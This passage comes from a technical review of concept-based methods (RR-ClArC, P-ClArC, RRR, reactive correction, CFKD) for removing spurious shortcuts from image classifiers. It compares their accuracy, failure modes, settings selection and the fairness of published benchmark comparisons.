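| EfficientNet-B0, X-rays | 78.2 / 44.3 | A-ClArC: 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC | 84.2 / 62.9 | A-ClArC: 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
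| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | A-ClArC: 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | 96.6 / 58.3 | RRR: 95.4 / 75.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

The paper reports that RR-ClArC outperformed all competitors on the biased test sets. It had the highest accuracy on them in eleven of the twelve cases and tied with P-ClArC in the other, VGG-16 on ImageNet. Several leads are too small to mean much. On the X-rays, RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC in VGG-16 by 0.3 points, with standard errors of 1.2 points for each. Its leads on CelebA, between 0.6 and 2.0 points, were also within the margin of error. The clearest lead was 16 points, for brightness in EfficientNet.

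RR-ClArC's stronger advantage is that it never failed badly. P-ClArC did as well as RR-ClArC on two datasets with VGG-16, but on the skin images with EfficientNet it reduced clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7% and biased accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%. RRR did well on collars, which a mask can outline, but left VGG-16's accuracy on brightened X-rays unchanged at 49.8%.

RR-ClArC's gains sometimes came with lower accuracy on clean images. EfficientNet lost 5.5 points on clean skin images and 4.6 on clean CelebA photographs. On CelebA, RRR scored 2.0 points lower than RR-ClArC on photographs with collars but 3.4 points higher on clean ones, so a developer who expects few collars might prefer it. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss on clean images when the artifact's direction overlaps with that of a useful feature, because the penalty suppresses both.

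RR-ClArC did not always remove the bias, either. After correction, VGG-16 was still 17 points less accurate on skin images with the hidden message than on clean ones. Its average sensitivity along the CAV had fallen by 97%, so most of the remaining effect probably reached the output through other directions.

The group's later papers focus more on the steps around the penalty than on the penalty itself. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses overlapping concepts by training CAVs to lie at right angles to one another, and tests them by adding or removing one concept without affecting related ones. In 2026, members of the group co-authored *ICON decomposition*, which presents a method for auditing which shortcuts a network relies on. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) studies activation steering, in which a person directly changes the components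 identified by an explanation.

### The TCAV score

Besides accuracy, Dreyer and colleagues report the TCAV score (Testing with CAVs), which Kim and colleagues introduced together with CAVs. It is the share of images with the artifact for which the directional derivative along h is positive:

TCAV = (number of artifact images with ∇ₐ f̃(a(x)) · h > 0) / (number of artifact images)

A score of 1 means moving along the CAV raises the output for every image, and 0 means it never does. If the model ignores the artifact, the remaining derivatives should be positive about half the time, so the ideal score is 0.5. In VGG-16 on the skin images, RR-ClArC lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.49.

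The score counts only the signs of the derivative, so it can understate or overstate a correction. In ResNet-18 on the skin images, RR-ClArC lowered the score only from 1.00 to 0.76, although the average size of the derivative fell by 99%. For EfficientNet on CelebA, RRR achieved a nearly perfect 0.50, but the average size fell by only about a quarter. RR-ClArC had a worse score there, 0.43, but reduced the average size to practically zero.

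In their appendix, Dreyer and colleagues also measure the size of the sensitivity, which solves this problem. But the test still uses the same CAV as the penalty. In the example with shared noise, a model corrected along (1, −1) is no longer sensitive in that direction, so the test detects no bias even though the artifact still adds 2.5 to the score.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues avoid this circularity by replacing the CAV with the actual change in activations when they add the artifact to each image. Their score still counts only signs, so accuracy on biased images is the more reliable test. When they corrected VGG-16 for the timestamp, the score was slightly closer to the ideal with a logistic-regression CAV than with a Pattern-CAV, but accuracy on biased images was 37% with the logistic-regression CAV and 69% with the Pattern-CAV.

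### Correcting one class only

A timestamp is no evidence of a tench, but a correction that makes the whole network ignore timestamps may also damage its ability to recognise digital clocks, because the shapes of digits are good evidence of a clock. RR-ClArC can avoid this by setting mᵢ to 1 for "tench" and 0 for every other class, so that the penalty covers only the "tench" score.

To test this, Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to images from all classes and picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most. For VGG-16 these included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "web site" and "cash machine". They then corrected the network and measured its accuracy on clean images of these classes. A-ClArC and P-ClArC significantly lowered this accuracy, as did RR-ClArC when it targeted all classes. RR-ClArC and RRR preserved it when they targeted only "tench". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious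 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), by other researchers, also counts this finer control as an advantage of RR-ClArC over P-ClArC.

In ResNet-18, P-ClArC instead raised accuracy on the selected classes. The method shifts each image's activation along the timestamp direction to the average for clean images, so an image that starts below that average has some of the timestamp direction added. This helps the network recognise things with digits or text.

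Targeting one class also has a drawback. The penalty stops a timestamp from raising the "tench" score, but the timestamp can still raise the "web site" score, so the network could mistake a timestamped photograph of a fish for a web site.

### Training cost

RR-ClArC computes an extra gradient for each image, but only from the output back to the CAV's layer, while RRR computes one all the way back to the pixels. In VGG-16, RR-ClArC made training about 20% slower on average and RRR about 73% slower. RR-ClArC's slowdown was 2% to 10% on three of the datasets but 67% on CelebA. The difference between the methods was much larger in EfficientNet, where RR-ClArC added 1% to 54% to the training time and RRR took 4 to 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

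## When do these corrections fail or harm the model?

A correction can do harm when the artifact's direction in latent space overlaps with that of a useful feature, because weakening one then weakens the other. For example, suppose the CAV in the toy network with one unit for band-aids and one for the lesion is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). A clean image with activations (0, 5) then has a value of 3 along this CAV. If clean images average 1, P-ClArC, which resets every image to that average, changes the activations to (−1.6, 3.8). The lesion activation drops by about a quarter, even though the image has no band-aid. RR-ClArC carries a similar risk during training.

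Suppressing a biased feature can also suppress useful features that overlap with it, which Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) call collateral damage in *Reactive Model Correction*. For example, if a horse classifier relies on hurdles, which have stripes, suppressing the hurdle direction could make it harder for the network to tell zebras from horses. They also found an overlap in a skin classifier, where photographs of pale skin or white patches had high values along the CAV for light reflections, although they contained no reflections. Pale skin and white patches may matter for the diagnosis.

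These corrections can severely reduce a model's accuracy on the affected class. Researchers in Melbourne and Western Australia, who have no connection to the Berlin group, planted a pattern in one class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday images. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reports that P-ClArC lowered accuracy on that class both with and without the pattern, which almost closed the gap between the two. For images without the pattern, accuracy fell from 94% to 17%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 94% to 88%, so a developer who checked only the overall figure could miss the damage to that class.

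### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues proposed reactive correction, which applies P-ClArC to an image only if a condition is met. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. If the condition holds, the later layers run again on corrected activations, and otherwise the first prediction stands. The researchers tested three conditions:

- **Class:** the network predicts a class that is associated with the artifact.
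- **Artifact:** a linear classifier detects the artifact in the image's activations.
- **Both:** the network predicts such a class and the classifier detects the artifact.

They also suggest conditions that they did not test, such as a high relevance of the artifact or a decision by a medical expert.

Their first tests used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. In one version with ten classes, they put up to ten background objects into half of the images of a single class. Suppressing all ten objects with P-ClArC reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing. With both conditions, it stayed at 93.3%. Reactive correction protects the images it leaves alone but can still ruin predictions for those it changes. EfficientNet-B0 also kept most of its accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy on birds with the objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%.

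In another version, with two classes, the researchers added a green box to a third of the training images of one class and labeled these images as the other class. With both conditions, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 12.1% to 97.0% on birds with a box and fell by only 1.2 points on clean images. VGG-16 and EfficientNet did not improve on birds with a box. P-ClArC had also failed on these two networks, so better conditions would not have helped.

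The researchers corrected for band-aids, skin markers and reflections in the ISIC 2019 skin photographs. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on a test set with a reflection pasted into every image.

| Correction | ResNet-18: clean / reflection (%) | VGG-16: clean / reflection (%) | EfficientNet-B0: clean / reflection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
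| P-ClArC on every image | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Class condition | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Artifact condition | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both conditions | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

With both conditions, no network lost more than a point on clean images, whereas with P-ClArC they lost 16 to 34 points. But the combination also corrected little, and ResNet-18 gained only 0.2 points on images with reflections. The class condition alone added 8 to 28 points on those images. The problem is probably the artifact detector. A perfect detector would have triggered the correction for every pasted reflection, and VGG-16 should then have come close to the 56.8% it reached with P-ClArC.

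Pahde and colleagues got better results with reactive P-ClArC in their 2025 extension. In ResNet-50, it kept accuracy on clean images at the level of the uncorrected network for all three planted artifacts, and it matched P-ClArC on biased images. RR-ClArC still did better on the biased images, most clearly for the black circle, where it reached 76% against 60% for reactive P-ClArC. In the vision transformer, reactive P-ClArC made almost no difference.

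Another way to limit the damage is to improve the CAV. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, members of the group added timestamps to 40% of the blonde celebrities in CelebA and to 0.5% of the others. They added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so that an ordinary CAV for timestamps would partly point towards boxes. P-ClArC with this CAV clearly lowered accuracy on clean images. With CAVs trained to lie at right angles to one another, the network did well on both clean and timestamped images. But this training only separates concepts that somebody has labelled. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, and few medical datasets have that many.

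### A test with very little data

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender of the Technical University of Berlin tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). They used five datasets, each with two classes and one spurious feature:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
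| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blonde? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle at its earliest stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

The researchers made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, giving nine datasets in total. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the spurious feature and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and only the other is skewed. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. A minority group, such as smiling people with a faint watermark, has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is less extreme, with 117 of its 1,507 images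 in the smallest group.

The main measure is average group accuracy (AGA). Two classes and two values of the spurious feature make four groups, and AGA is the plain average of the accuracies in these groups:

AGA = (Acc₁ + Acc₂ + Acc₃ + Acc₄) / 4

A network that judges the squares only by their background gets two groups right and two wrong, so its AGA is 50%. The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares was close to this at 51.1%, although its ordinary validation accuracy was 97.5%.

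Delzer and Bender compared the two ClArC methods with three others. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) gives more weight to groups on which the network does badly. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds edited images to the training data. The table shows each method's AGA on test images. Methods that need labels for the spurious feature were given correct labels.

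| Setting | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | CFKD | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 91.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 79.6 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 86.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
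| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 87.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

RR-ClArC came second overall, with an average AGA of 78.9% across the nine settings, compared with 84.1% for CFKD, 75.2% for P-ClArC and 64.7% without correction. It was the best method on asymmetric Squares and symmetric Camelyon17. On asymmetric Camelyon17 it did not raise AGA, though accuracy in the worst group rose from 42.1% to 54.9%. For gender in CelebA Blond, only CFKD achieved more than a small gain.

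### Where the labels come from

These results depend on having training and validation images in which the spurious feature is already labelled. Developers often have no such labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters explanations. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers, who knew what they were looking for, had to plot the explanations and draw the clusters by hand.

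Even so, they got no usable labels in four of the nine settings: both versions of Blond, symmetric Camelyon17 and asymmetric Smiling. (The study's text names symmetric Smiling instead, but its tables and a figure contain results for the symmetric version and none for the asymmetric one.) In Blond, the images often clustered by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, a black bar on a few images stood out more than the colour cast. The background colour and the black bar may also be shortcuts, but they were not the ones the researchers wanted to correct.

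The SpRAy labels were sometimes poor. In symmetric Smiling, 30 images were labeled as unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged in that group. RR-ClArC's AGA in this setting was 57.0% with SpRAy labels and 68.7% with correct ones. On Follicles, it was 79.8% with correct labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy labels, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. P-ClArC computes its CAV from the same labels but improved on the uncorrected network in all five settings.

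Bad labels don't explain all of the results. For symmetric Squares, the SpRAy labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the correct ones. Correct labels should do at least as well, so a gap this large suggests that chance played a large part in the results.

### Choosing settings with two validation images

Much of that chance arises when the researchers choose the settings. For RR-ClArC, they had to pick the penalty weight λ, the layer, the kind of CAV, the form of the penalty and the number of training epochs. They tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest AGA on the validation images.

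When a group has only two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes AGA by 12.5 points. A poor combination that classifies 30% of a minority group correctly has a 9% chance of getting two random images right, while a good one that classifies 80% correctly has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong. The more combinations the researchers try, the more likely it is that a poor one scores highest by luck.

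In Delzer and Bender's experiments with P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, layer 1 did best on the validation images, but layer 6 did best on the test images. On Follicles, they selected a CAV from a linear classifier, which gave a test AGA of 76.6%. A Pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the combination of settings that ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well as the best one with correct labels. The noisy labels had therefore led the researchers to keep a worse corrected network, but had not ruined the correction itself.

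RR-ClArC suffers more from this than simpler methods because it has more settings and reacts strongly to small changes in them. Good settings did not transfer between the two versions of one dataset. Each attempt also takes longer, over 200 epochs in some cases compared with at most 25 for P-ClArC.

The range of λ tested may also have limited RR-ClArC's performance. Delzer and Bender searched from 0.1 to 10⁷, but Dreyer and colleagues' best values for hand X-rays were above 10⁷, and in 2025 Pahde and colleagues chose values from 10 to 5 × 10¹². Delzer and Bender may therefore have stopped their search too early, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the right scale depends on the network and the form of the penalty.

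### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

CFKD needs no labels for the spurious feature because an expert judges edited images instead. An image generator alters each training image slightly until the network changes its prediction, which produces a "counterfactual". For a photograph of an unsmiling person, the generator might turn up the corners of the mouth or make a watermark bolder. The expert, or "teacher", judges whether the person is now smiling. If only the watermark has changed, the edited image is added to the training data with its old label, "not smiling". Retraining on many such images teaches the network that a bold watermark does not mean a smile.

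CFKD fills the minority groups with new examples, so it works even if they are empty at the start. By contrast, RR-ClArC needs at least one class that has images both with and without the feature to compute its CAV. CFKD also uses its own measure to choose when to stop, feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) had already compared CFKD with RR-ClArC on the same five datasets. CFKD had the higher AGA on four, by 4 to 16 points, and RR-ClArC led on Camelyon17 with 81.3% against 78.7%. The 2026 study adds little independent support for this, because the two papers probably report many of the same runs. All five CFKD scores and four of the five RR-ClArC scores from 2025 exactly match the 2026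 study's results for Follicles and the symmetric versions.

The 2025 paper also varied the number of images and the strength of the spurious correlation on Squares and Smiling. As the number of images grew, RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD but still scored lower. As the spurious correlation became stronger, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell sharply, while CFKD's stayed fairly stable. Without any spurious correlation, the two methods produced similar gains, though RR-ClArC needed an extensive search for good settings.

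CFKD depends on its image generator and its teacher. When Bender and colleagues replaced their method for producing counterfactuals with each of three older ones on Camelyon17, CFKD did no better than the uncorrected network. In the 2026 study, CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because only an expert can tell whether an edited tissue image is realistic.

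### How fair are the comparisons?

Bender developed CFKD, and the design of the tests favours it. The main experiments used a second network as the teacher instead of a person, and the researchers had trained that network on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such a network could use it in place of the biased one. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher, with good results, but only on Squares, where anyone can see whether the square or the background has changed. A human teacher would also have a considerable workload, because the 2026 study generated four counterfactuals per image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images.

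Other choices favoured RR-ClArC. In the main comparisons it had perfect labels for the spurious feature, which CFKD did not use, and the researchers tuned RR-ClArC's settings much more thoroughly than CFKD's.

Despite its title, the 2026 study did not repeat the 2024 experiments of Dreyer and colleagues, so it does not refute their results. In the 2024 experiments, each planted artifact was mainly a clear-cut addition to one class. In the 2026 study, the spurious features often vary continuously, like the opacity of a watermark, and both classes contain examples of each value. The studies also differ in training time and amount of data. The 2026 results show that RR-ClArC can still work with very few counterexamples, but a developer who has so few cannot reliably tell whether it has worked.

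The ranking may not carry over to other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another, and advise developers to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. In the 2026 results, for example, DFR was the weakest method on Squares but the best on asymmetric Camelyon17.

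Few people outside Berlin have tested these corrections. Delzer and Bender knew of no earlier benchmark suite that included RR-ClArC, and they are not entirely separate from its developers, since Christopher Anders co-authored both *From Hope to Safety* and the first CFKD paper, in 2023. The Australian researchers tested only the older ClArC methods, and they too were promoting a rival method, one that edits the weights of the layer most responsible for the error. On skin photographs with coloured patches, A-ClArC reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without a patch from 26 points to 5, but accuracy without a patch fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Their own method reduced the gap to 1.5 points and kept accuracy without a patch at 61.0%.
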